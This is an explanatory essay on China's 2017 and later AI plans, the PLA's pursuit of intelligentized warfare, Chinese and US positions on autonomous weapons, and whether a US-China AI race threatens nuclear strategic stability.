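# China's goal of AI leadership, autonomous weapons, and whether a US-China AI race endangers strategic stability

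## The argument and the ideas it rests on

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world leader in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to use AI in their weapons, command, training and support, a programme they call intelligentization (智能化). The United States is building AI into its own forces, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Many analysts conclude that a fast US-China competition in AI could make war between the two more likely. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that destabilising advances in AI could "raise the odds of great-power conflict".

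The claim is that a fast AI race makes war between the United States and China more likely than it would be if both moved slowly. This can be true even if war is unlikely, so some years of peace would not refute it. That makes the claim hard to test, and any assessment of it depends a good deal on how its terms are defined.

### Strategic stability and the security dilemma

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build more or newer weapons (arms-race stability). Rivals can have one kind of stability without the other. For example, an arms race to build submarines that nobody can find may leave both sides with less reason to strike first than they had before.

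Crisis stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. That ability depends on how many weapons would survive. If a state has N warheads and an attacker can find and destroy a share p of them, N × (1 − p) remain. In an invented example with 300 warheads and p at 90 per cent, 30 survive, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. If p rises to 99 per cent, only 3 survive, and missile defences might stop those. A state in that position, as its rival knows, has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

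Better ways of finding hidden weapons threaten small arsenals first, because a state with 3,000 warheads would still have 30 left if an attacker found and destroyed 99 per cent of them. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, said in an interview with Gady (2020), *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, that AI could make second-strike forces more vulnerable. Kania added that China might have particular cause for concern because it had kept a more limited arsenal, although the PLA was already expanding it.

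A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. For example, a state that builds missile defences to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, so the neighbour builds more missiles, even though both governments want only safety. The classic account is Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma".

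That condition may not hold between the US and China. A commentary on the website China-US Focus argued that their rivalry is worse than a security dilemma, because each government also hopes to use new technology to change things in its own favour, and that the two could "win the race but lose security". If the commentary is right, reassurance will calm them less than the textbook security dilemma suggests, because some of each side's fears are justified.

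### Autonomous weapons, piloted weapons and advice

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the US Defense Department's definition, which *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) contrasts with several looser terms used in China. A remotely piloted weapon has a human operator elsewhere who steers it, chooses the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends actions to a commander, who still decides.

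Suppose a navy wants to sink a particular warship with a drone. If the drone is remotely piloted, an operator on shore watches the video, recognises the ship and orders the attack. If it is autonomous, the operator sends it towards a stretch of sea, and its software identifies the ship and attacks. A decision-support system at headquarters might search satellite images, mark one ship as hostile and recommend a strike, which an officer accepts or rejects.

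A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Kania noted that an observer cannot readily tell from a weapon's appearance whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. A parade photograph is therefore little evidence of whether a person or software will choose the target. Decision-support software does not appear in the photograph, and an international ban on "killer robots" would not cover it. This matters because several of the routes to nuclear danger involve software that advises commanders and do not require an autonomous weapon.

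### The four links

The argument runs as follows.

1. **China aims to lead the world in AI.** The evidence is official: government plans, leaders' speeches, military writings. Such texts are good evidence of intention and poor evidence of ability.
2. **That aim reaches China's weapons.** Here the evidence is what the PLA buys, tests and displays, with the difficulty about appearances just described.
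3. **The United States and China speed each other up.** Measurements of chips, models and spending can show how fast each country is moving. Whether one moves *because of* the other is a question about motives, and for that the timing of decisions and the reasons officials gave are more useful. Theory can explain why rivals in a race might take risks they would otherwise avoid.
4. **The speed makes war or nuclear use more likely.** No two nuclear powers have fought a major war with advanced AI, so all the evidence is indirect. It consists of theory about deterrence, the record of past arms races, and wargames and experiments. Agreements between Washington and Beijing also bear on this link, because they might weaken it.

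Each link in the list matters more than the one before it but has less evidence behind it. Someone who gave each link an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier links held, would give the whole chain only about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 to the fourth power). But the warning can hold without the first link. If China wanted only to keep pace with the United States, its army would still buy AI and the Pentagon would still react. The warning fails without the fourth link, because the competition would then be expensive but would not threaten strategic stability.

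Sceptics of the race mostly dispute the third link. Companies in both countries have commercial reasons to hurry, and if those reasons explain the pace, restraint by one government would not slow the other. People who think AI could make deterrence more stable dispute the fourth link.

### Where the argument came from

In September 2017, Elon Musk gave a crude version of the argument when he wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. That month, Kania (2017), in *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution*, called such fears premature and focused on more mundane uses of AI that worried almost nobody. An image-recognition program might mistake something in a satellite photograph for a threat, or a translation program might garble an intercepted message. Either error could give a leader false information during a crisis,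 even though neither program fires weapons. Kania briefly acknowledged that AI might also correct errors caused by human bias.

She objected to the phrase "arms race" in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She argued that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology, that most of its uses are civilian, and that Chinese and American researchers were working together on it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likewise compared AI to the combustion engine or electricity. "AI race", meaning competition to develop and use AI faster than the other country, is therefore a wider term than "arms race", which concerns weapons. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that describing the competition as an arms race itself creates new risks.

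Kania's main statement of the argument is an essay from about early 2019 for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. She called the "arms race" idea "inadequate and incomplete as a concept at best", but warned that advances in AI could still worsen security dilemmas between great powers.

Part of the case is the history of how each country has reacted to the other. In spring 2016 Google's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go, and Chinese officials worried about the West's lead. They worried more when the US made its first moves towards a national AI strategy that same year. China issued its own plan in 2017. Americans then became alarmed about China, and the US launched a national AI initiative in February 2019. The two militaries also reacted to each other. The Pentagon had begun its "Third Offset" strategy to seek new advantages from learning machines and autonomy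 because Chinese and Russian forces were catching up. The PLA studied the strategy closely and pushed its own modernisation harder.

This is decent evidence for the third link, though a sequence of reactions does not show what either country would have done without the other. Kania wrote only that fear of Western AI drove China's decision "to some extent". The same Hoover Institution essay traces state support for Chinese AI research to the late 1980s, long before AlphaGo.

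Kania next discusses improvements that a rival cannot see. Satellite photographs can reveal a new missile silo, but not a better target-recognition program inside an old missile. Each military must therefore guess at the other's progress, and Kania expected both to overestimate it. Overestimates lead to more spending, which the other side then notices and answers. But a government that cannot tell how good its rival's systems are may also hesitate to attack. This uncertainty therefore threatens arms-race stability fairly directly, and crisis stability only if leaders trust their own estimates too much.

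AI errors are the more direct danger in a crisis. Kania wrote that AI systems make "mistakes no human would make", and make more of them when a situation falls outside what their designers expected, as when software moves from virtual training to the real world. A confrontation between nuclear powers is almost by definition such a situation, because there are so few examples to learn from. The Hoover Institution essay cites press reports of a Chinese project to put decision-support software on nuclear submarines to lighten the commander's workload. At a basic level, the software would interpret sonar signals, and the commander would still make the decisions but would base them on that interpretation.

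This worry exists in China too. Kania cited Zhu Qichao, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, on the risks of greater speed and of error. In 2020 Kania added that a military trying to catch up might rush to field weapons it had not properly tested.

The Hoover Institution essay also concedes that better early warning, aided by AI, could be stabilising, because it could make China more confident that it can respond quickly to a nuclear attack. A government that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to fear a surprise, and so less reason to fire first. But a government that relies on its warning system is also more exposed to false alarms. Whether AI in early warning helps or harms depends on how often the system is wrong, how much its users trust it, and whether they have time to check. These are partly empirical questions, and better AI could change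 the answers.

Later writers have extended the argument. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the danger to AI-enhanced conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces, and to the growing speed of war. Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, writing for CNAS in 2023, examined five ways military AI could undermine stability between the United States and China.

AI has also advanced since Kania wrote about systems that were "far from intelligent". In 2017 Kania thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was a fairly distant prospect, but in 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that AI researchers now anticipate it. If systems make fewer mistakes, Kania's argument from error is weaker, unless commanders respond by trusting them with more. The argument from invisible improvements is stronger, because a rival's software may now improve a great deal in a year without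 any change that a satellite could photograph.

Specialists also disagree about where the danger lies. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a set of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania about the prospect of AI as capable as people across most tasks. The contributors debated whether the worst risks come from the uncertain period before such AI exists or from the race to build it, and whether it would alter the nuclear balance at all or mainly put destructive power in more hands.

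### Two terms with shifting meanings

For decades, "strategic stability" was a term used mostly by nuclear specialists. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments announced a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". Teng (2026), in *A new vision of China-U.S. relations*, relayed the Chinese foreign ministry's explanation, which has four parts, none of them about missiles: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within limits, manageable differences, and a peace both can expect to last. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, judged that the phrase concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

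The two governments mean different things by "strategic stability" even in its diplomatic sense. Liu compared their accounts of the summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. The White House linked the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and to trade, including aircraft and farm goods. Beijing linked it to respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet left out. In July 2026, two Chinese commentators complained in Beijing Review's *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning* that the American wording would reduce a long-term framework to a series of bargains.

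By 19 November Xi was using the American words himself. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), the official Chinese account of a further meeting, quotes him on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" and reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Such a plan could deal only with soybeans and drug smuggling and leave each side's incentive to strike first unchanged.

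The other term is "super intelligence". In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, reported that in November the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who had asked whether AI might have caused a nationwide halt to flights. But in December Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still wrote "AI". An American official who talks of winning the race for super intelligence may mean machines that outthink every human expert, or image-recognition software for a drone, and often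 only the rest of the sentence will show which.

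## What China's plans and military writings say

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Kania and three others translated it into English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage. But most of the plan is about civilian life. Officials were to use AI in farming, courts, hospitals, elderly care and traffic control, and to detect threats to public safety.

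### The 2017 plan

The plan has three stages. For each, the State Council set a general aim and two targets for industry size, one for the "core" AI industry and one for "related" industries. The core industry is roughly the business of making AI, and related industries are the larger business that AI helps to drive.

| By | General aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the world's advanced level | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
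| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and use, as its main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The aim for 2020 was modest because the State Council thought that China was behind. It wrote that China ranked second in the world in scientific papers and patents, and led in speech and image recognition. But it admitted that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists. These admissions make the plan look like a real working document, although officials also list weaknesses to justify spending.

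Defence is one of the plan's main tasks, though it takes up little of the text. The task comes under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and money between civilian and defence bodies. The State Council told research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to set up regular channels of communication. It wanted civilian researchers to join major defence projects, and the two sides to share laboratories and agree common standards. It also wanted technology to flow in both directions, so that military AI would find civilian uses too.

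The State Council's plan lists three military uses of AI: "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". "Military deduction" means wargaming and simulation. The first two uses are therefore software that helps commanders think, and only the third covers weapons and other equipment.

### Which targets China has met

In March 2026 China's industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030. Nine months later Wei Wei, an official at the same ministry, gave the same total in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Wei was probably repeating the estimate for 2025, since the number of AI companies had risen from 6,200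 to 6,600 by then.

It is less clear whether related industries met their target of 5 trillion yuan by 2025. The nearest figure is an estimate of 4.77 trillion from the research institute CCID, reported by China Daily. But CCID seems to have measured a "smart economy" that it defined in its own way, so its estimate cannot show whether China met the target. *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Zheng Shanjie, the head of China's planning commission, expects these industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, which is the same target China set in 2017.

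Such totals depend heavily on what officials count. Wei also said that Chinese companies had shipped more than 100 million "intelligent terminals", including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. The industry looks much larger if the whole price of an AI phone counts as AI revenue than if only the software does.

The main goal for 2030 is to lead the world in AI theory, technology and use, which revenue can't measure. In 2017 the State Council listed high-end chips among the things China lacked, and in December 2026 Wei was still promising a push for breakthroughs in them. China can be well ahead of its revenue targets and still have one of the weaknesses the plan was meant to fix.

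### The plans of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued "AI Plus", a policy to get people to use AI. The targets for AI agents and new smart devices are a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The policy's six fields are science, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. None of them is military, although the State Council also asked officials to get better at using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security".

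In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing's priority in the plan is to spread AI through the economy, not only to invent the most advanced systems. If so, the Chinese government's idea of AI leadership differs somewhat from the common view in Washington. One country could lead in putting AI into factories and another in building the most capable model, and both could believe they were ahead.

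But China is still pursuing the most advanced AI systems. In EUCLERA's translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to explore "pathways towards general AI", to study building very large computing clusters, and to take "unconventional measures" to make breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies.

The defence chapters are more direct than anything in the 2017 plan. The government says it will "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces", along with ways to counter such forces. It also wants the military to make better use of its data. The same passage opens with a promise to strengthen China's "strategic deterrence forces", which are chiefly nuclear, to ensure "global strategic balance and stability". Chinese planners therefore present a stronger nuclear force as stabilising, presumably because more of it would survive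 an attack. An American planner who reads the same passage sees a rival building up nuclear and AI forces together, and that perception can start a security dilemma.

The defence publisher Janes also read the plan as giving priority to "intelligentised" warfare. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang compared the plan with those of 2016 and 2021. Unmanned and intelligent warfare, the use of military data and an "intelligentized military system" all appear for the first time in a five-year plan under Xi. Much of the rest repeats old instructions, which Tang took as a sign that earlier reforms had disappointed the leadership.

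That inference is convincing for military-civil fusion. Xi set up a commission for it in 2017, but two years later the military's own newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions. According to Tang, civilian firms are still often shut out of the defence supply chain. The government's answer in 2026 is to improve "green channels", fast routes for the PLA to adopt civilian technology, which suggests that the old routes have not worked well.

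Tang also thinks this plan may have more effect than earlier ones. The government has issued detailed regulations alongside it, and recent purges have shown senior officers that they can be punished for disobedience. If the reforms work, Tang expects the PLA's capabilities to grow faster than outsiders have seen so far. This forecast depends on discipline inside a secretive army, and there is little evidence yet to check it against.

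### How a civilian goal becomes a military question

The State Council's plan about farms and hospitals is relevant to the study of Chinese weapons because the civilian technology it promotes could also have military uses. The State Council wanted Chinese companies to lead the world in unmanned aircraft and pattern recognition. Suppose one of them builds a crop-spraying drone that recognises vehicles and people so that it can avoid them. Its software would be a good start on a system for finding and attacking missile launchers.

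The company has no reason of its own to take that next step, but military-civil fusion gives it one. Under the plan, officials are to move civilian AI quickly into defence, and Xi has ordered the PLA to use more of it. The PLA can gain more from the company's software as it becomes better and cheaper. Foreign defence ministries therefore have good reason to worry about a goal of civilian leadership, even if most of the people working towards it never think about war.

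But the transfer can fail at several points. The company may not get the permits it needs to sell to the military. The PLA may have too few pictures of foreign launchers, especially under camouflage or in bad weather, to train the software. Or nobody may test the software properly before a war. Analysts can't tell from government plans whether any of this has happened, so they have to look at what the PLA buys and displays, and at what its officers and engineers write about their difficulties.

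### Why the PLA turned to AI

Chinese writers on military AI have paid close attention to the United States from the beginning. For *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, researchers at Lancaster University searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They reviewed all 140 results, which were published between 1988 and 2022. Military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them.

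The oldest article, from 1988, is about decision-support software. Its author, Qian Xiaojiang, noted how fast the Americans were developing it and told Chinese readers to "have some sense of urgency". But interest stayed minimal until 2015 and then rose quickly. In late 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, had introduced the Third Offset Strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. AlphaGo's victories at Go followed in 2016.

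AlphaGo could alarm an army because a Go player, like a commander, has to choose among a vast number of possible moves against an opponent who is trying to win. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles, co-written by Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, explains how AlphaGo works and concludes that it could revolutionise military decision-making.

Another of Hu's arguments helps to explain the urgency, even when no war is in sight. Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization (using information technology, for example to improve command and guide precise strikes) and intelligentization. Hu thought that an army that had fallen behind in mechanization could catch up by buying newer machines, and that it could also catch up gradually in informatization. With AI, Hu wrote, "Once we can’t catch up,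 we may never catch up", because a war might not allow the time.

Some foreign analysts found the State Council's AI plan of July 2017 strikingly similar to two AI reports that the White House had published the year before, down to particular recommendations. Later in 2017, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. The government's defence white paper of July 2019, quoted in Kania's study for Brookings (2020), warned of "technology surprise" and "a growing technological generation gap", and said that intelligentized war was "on the horizon".

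The articles are better evidence than the order of events alone that the two countries speed each other up, because the writers give their reasons. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Wang Li, an employee of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that the Americans meant to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

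But AI was advancing everywhere in those years, so Chinese officers would probably have written more about it whatever the Pentagon did. An engineer at a defence electronics company also has an incentive to warn of an American lead, because the warning supports buying more defence electronics. American generals and contractors have the same incentive when they talk about China.

China Daily later quoted Wang Yiming, a former senior researcher for the State Council, as saying that US attempts at containment had spurred China to new breakthroughs. Officials like to say that foreign pressure has failed, so the remark proves little about the breakthroughs, but it suggests that some people in Beijing see American restrictions as a reason to go faster.

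### Catching up or overtaking

Chinese military writers mostly thought that China was behind in the AI race, although many people in Washington have argued that it is winning or has already won. The Lancaster researchers found that these writers often admired the United States and focused on catching up with it, not on overtaking it. Some thought that China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting military AI to practical use. Dahm (2020) similarly reported in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese military believed it was losing the competition.

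A study by Ryan Fedasiuk for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that this pessimism went too far. Fedasiuk analysed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. These writers tended to credit the United States with more military AI than public reports supported, and some relied on outdated or wrong projections. Fedasiuk compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans feared a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles.

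If each side believes the other is ahead, both will hurry, even if neither wants superiority. Kania predicted roughly this when she wrote that rivals who cannot see each other's software will overestimate it. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to justify faster research and more investment.

Still, China's goal for 2030 is to lead the world in AI, not just to draw level. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve". The phrase comes from racing, where a driver may pass a faster car on a bend. Liu meant that a change in technology gives an army that is behind a chance to overtake that it would not otherwise have.

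*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), another CSET study, reported that Chinese defence scholars saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or surpass it. The two findings fit together fairly well if catching up is the immediate task and surpassing the United States is a later hope. The State Council's stages follow the same order.

The mood has probably also changed since those articles appeared. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed the confidence of the new five-year plan China adopted in March 2026. One of them, Meicen Sun, said that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were "doing the catching up". But greater confidence in the civilian government does not prove that the PLA has stopped worrying.

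### What PLA writers hope for

The PLA hopes to use AI for much more than robots. Kania expected uses including autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, wargames and training, information warfare, and advice to commanders, according to a summary of her research from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force. The experts Fedasiuk studied were most optimistic about using AI to find, track and strike targets, chiefly with smarter munitions, drones and surveillance software. The writers Bresnick studied thought AI would also help commanders decide faster by shortening the cycle in which they observe, interpret, decide and act.

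Speed raises the question of what people will still do, and military writers often answer it by placing the human in relation to a "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it. A human outside the loop has activated the weapon and no longer intervenes. A weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous, because it will attack if the supervisor does nothing.

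Some PLA writers expect the human role to move from "in" to "on" to "outside" the loop as fighting gets faster. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes their idea of a point at which people can no longer think fast enough to keep up. Past that point, a commander who insisted on approving every shot would lose to one who did not.

This reasoning is strong for some kinds of combat and weak for others. A ship under attack from a hundred small drones has only seconds to respond, and a crew that debates each shot will probably lose the ship. In a nuclear crisis, leaders may do better to slow down, since taking an hour to check a warning could prevent a war. A military organised for rapid combat may find it hard to slow down in a nuclear crisis.

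These are also the opinions of individual officers and scholars. Bresnick noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and that its definitions of the term were deliberately vague. Some of the writers Bresnick studied predicted that machines would greatly reduce the number of soldiers on the battlefield. But that would be equally true if people controlled all the machines remotely, so the prediction does not show that the PLA wants machines to choose their own targets.

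### What they fear

Bresnick told Lawfare that a common belief in Washington was that the Chinese took the dangers of AI less seriously than Americans did. Nobody could give Bresnick a satisfactory reason for believing this, so Bresnick spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts had written for one another.

For the study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022, then concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing and using the technology. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the other 11 list no author affiliation. For each article, Bresnick logged the problems raised and the remedies proposed.

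Many of the writers distrusted AI, as did Zhu Qichao, the professor whose warnings about speed and error Kania had cited. They complained that nobody could explain how a neural network reaches its recommendations, so an officer would not know when to believe one. They doubted that the systems would work in conditions that differed from their training, or that people could always control them. They also worried that officers would trust the systems too much. Some warned against using AI in nuclear command or early warning because its reasoning is so hard to explain.

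The complaints about data are more specific to China. The PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training machines. Its exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts at a naval academy in Dalian wrote that the military still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others pointed out that even data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly, because an enemy will try to deceive Chinese sensors.

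They proposed that the PLA get around the data shortage by generating artificial data, using methods that learn from few examples, or hiring commercial firms that are good at processing data. Hiring commercial firms would be a form of military-civil fusion and would face the obstacles that Tang described.

Bresnick also reported that the experts thought the PLA's standards and its testing of new systems were not rigorous enough. An army that distrusts its AI may not use it in a crisis, which is fairly safe. The danger to strategic stability is much greater if the army tests the AI badly and still fields it because the Americans have something similar.

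Most of the writers Bresnick cited believed that the new technologies could harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and by making escalation harder to control. Fedasiuk had found the same view among the earlier group of experts, who argued most often that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation and that it could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried in particular about American AI, which might overwhelm China's air defences, break into its command systems or leave its leaders less time to respond to an attack. One of the weapons they had in mind was an American anti-ship missile that uses AI.

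The writers Bresnick studied feared AI and repeatedly called it a "double-edged sword", but they still wanted the PLA to develop it because they thought it offered the best chance of winning a future war. Open doubt about the PLA's pursuit of AI was rare among the 140 articles in the Lancaster study. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were exceptions, warning that adopting AI hastily could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

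### How much weight the texts can bear

The Chinese government has real power over companies and can direct a great deal of money, so its plans are more than publicity, but they are still aspirations. Fedasiuk pointed out that high-level plans are poor guides to what engineers build, and that a sceptic can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Fedasiuk therefore turned to journal articles by people who work on the technology.

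The articles have their own biases, which can overstate or understate the PLA's weaknesses. Officers who want a bigger budget may exaggerate the American lead, while those who fear for their careers may play down the PLA's failings, and censors may remove articles that are too frank. Bresnick allowed for this caution by treating general recommendations as hints of weakness. If an author wrote that the military should develop better sensors, Bresnick took it as evidence that the present ones were not good enough. That is often a reasonable guess, but engineers may also recommend better sensors when the present ones are excellent.

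The studies by Bresnick and the Lancaster researchers also probably drew on some of the same articles, because both used the same database and covered the years 2020 to 2022. Their agreement that Chinese writers saw the United States as ahead is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent studies would give. Few of the writers they read would have known about the PLA's most secret projects or been free to write about them.

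Both studies also stop at the end of 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI has improved a lot since then, and some of the problems may have become smaller. Newer models often need fewer examples to learn a task, which would help an army with little combat experience. But better models won't give the PLA recent combat experience or make its officers test a system properly before they rely on it.

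## What China and the United States say about autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018, at UN talks in Geneva, Chinese diplomats said that China wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. They stressed that the ban should cover only use, which would leave every country free to develop and build them. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. In the CNAS article *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Kania interpreted the two announcements together as a sign that China was being deliberately vague.

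The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the April meeting. They decide by consensus, so in practice any one country can block a decision.

### China's narrow ban

China had gone further in December 2016, when it supported a legally binding protocol modelled on the one for blinding lasers. But as Kania noted in Lawfare, China's next position paper omitted that support, only days before Chinese diplomats in Geneva asked for a ban. China's written and spoken positions within that week therefore differed on whether a new treaty was needed.

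A ban on use alone has a close precedent in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons but not to develop them. Such a ban can restrain armies in wartime, especially if each expects the other to retaliate in kind. It does much less for arms-race stability, because each side would still have to assume that the other was building the weapons and might use them.

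The definition is a bigger problem than the ban covering only use. In the 2018 paper, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind. The essay *China’s position on autonomous weapons* describes these as essential features. If all five are essential, a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the ban.

A hypothetical autonomous anti-ship drone attacks the first warship of a particular class it finds. The drone's crew can recall it by radio until the last few seconds.

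| Characteristic | What China means by it | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload big enough to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguably not, because the crew can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it is active | No |
| Indiscriminate effects | It kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets | No, it attacks one class of warship |
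| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No, its software is fixed |

The drone picks its own target and sinks a ship with a hundred or more people aboard, yet it clearly has only one of the five characteristics in China's definition. The recall button alone excludes it from that definition, even if nobody presses it.

The button may also fail, because a warship under threat will try to jam the drone's radio link, and nobody can stop a drone that carries on after losing contact. China's wording does not make clear whether such a drone counts as one that people can terminate. This matters because a war between China and the United States would involve heavy jamming.

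It is also hard to think of an army that would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because such a weapon would kill indiscriminately, its owner could not switch it off, and it would change in ways its designers had not foreseen. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to such weapons would add little.

### The papers of 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military uses of AI in general. In it, China asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It named miscalculation, escalation, and damage to global strategic balance and stability among the dangers. The Chinese government has therefore officially endorsed a version of the warning that competition in AI could make nuclear rivals less secure. It was presumably thinking mainly of American AI, as the Chinese experts in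 Fedasiuk's study were.

The paper contains principles but no prohibitions. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* criticized China for avoiding any mention of restrictions on machines that choose targets and fire on their own. China has nonetheless continued to present the paper as evidence that it acts responsibly. In a submission to the CCW, China (2025) cited it as part of a "responsible and constructive approach" to military AI.

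In 2022 China proposed that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments favour a similar structure but would prohibit many more weapons. China's criteria for unacceptable weapons largely repeat the characteristics it listed in 2018, starting with lethality and a complete absence of human control. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war. The anti-ship drone would probably be acceptable.

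China's 2022 paper still improves on its 2018 position in one respect. The 2018 position did not address weapons outside China's definition, while the 2022 paper proposes some rules for them.

### The American directive

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who tries to interfere with it. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before they reach the troops.

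But the directive does not forbid any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A commander's judgment can count as "appropriate" even if it was exercised hours earlier, when deciding where to send a drone and what it should look for. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as the supervised guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast for a crew to handle. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

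The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon much more broadly than China does. Its definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so it covers the anti-ship drone. But the United States has not tried to make that definition international law. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US working paper for the Geneva talks, sets out the Pentagon's terms but calls for countries to identify characteristics of the weapons instead of negotiating a definition.

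The two governments would therefore allow much the same thing, though they describe it very differently. China would consider the drone acceptable because its crew can recall it. The United States would classify it as autonomous, and the Pentagon could field it after testing and a senior review.

The directive has one advantage over China's papers, which is that Pentagon programme managers must follow it. China's papers are proposals to other governments, and China has published no comparable rule for the PLA.

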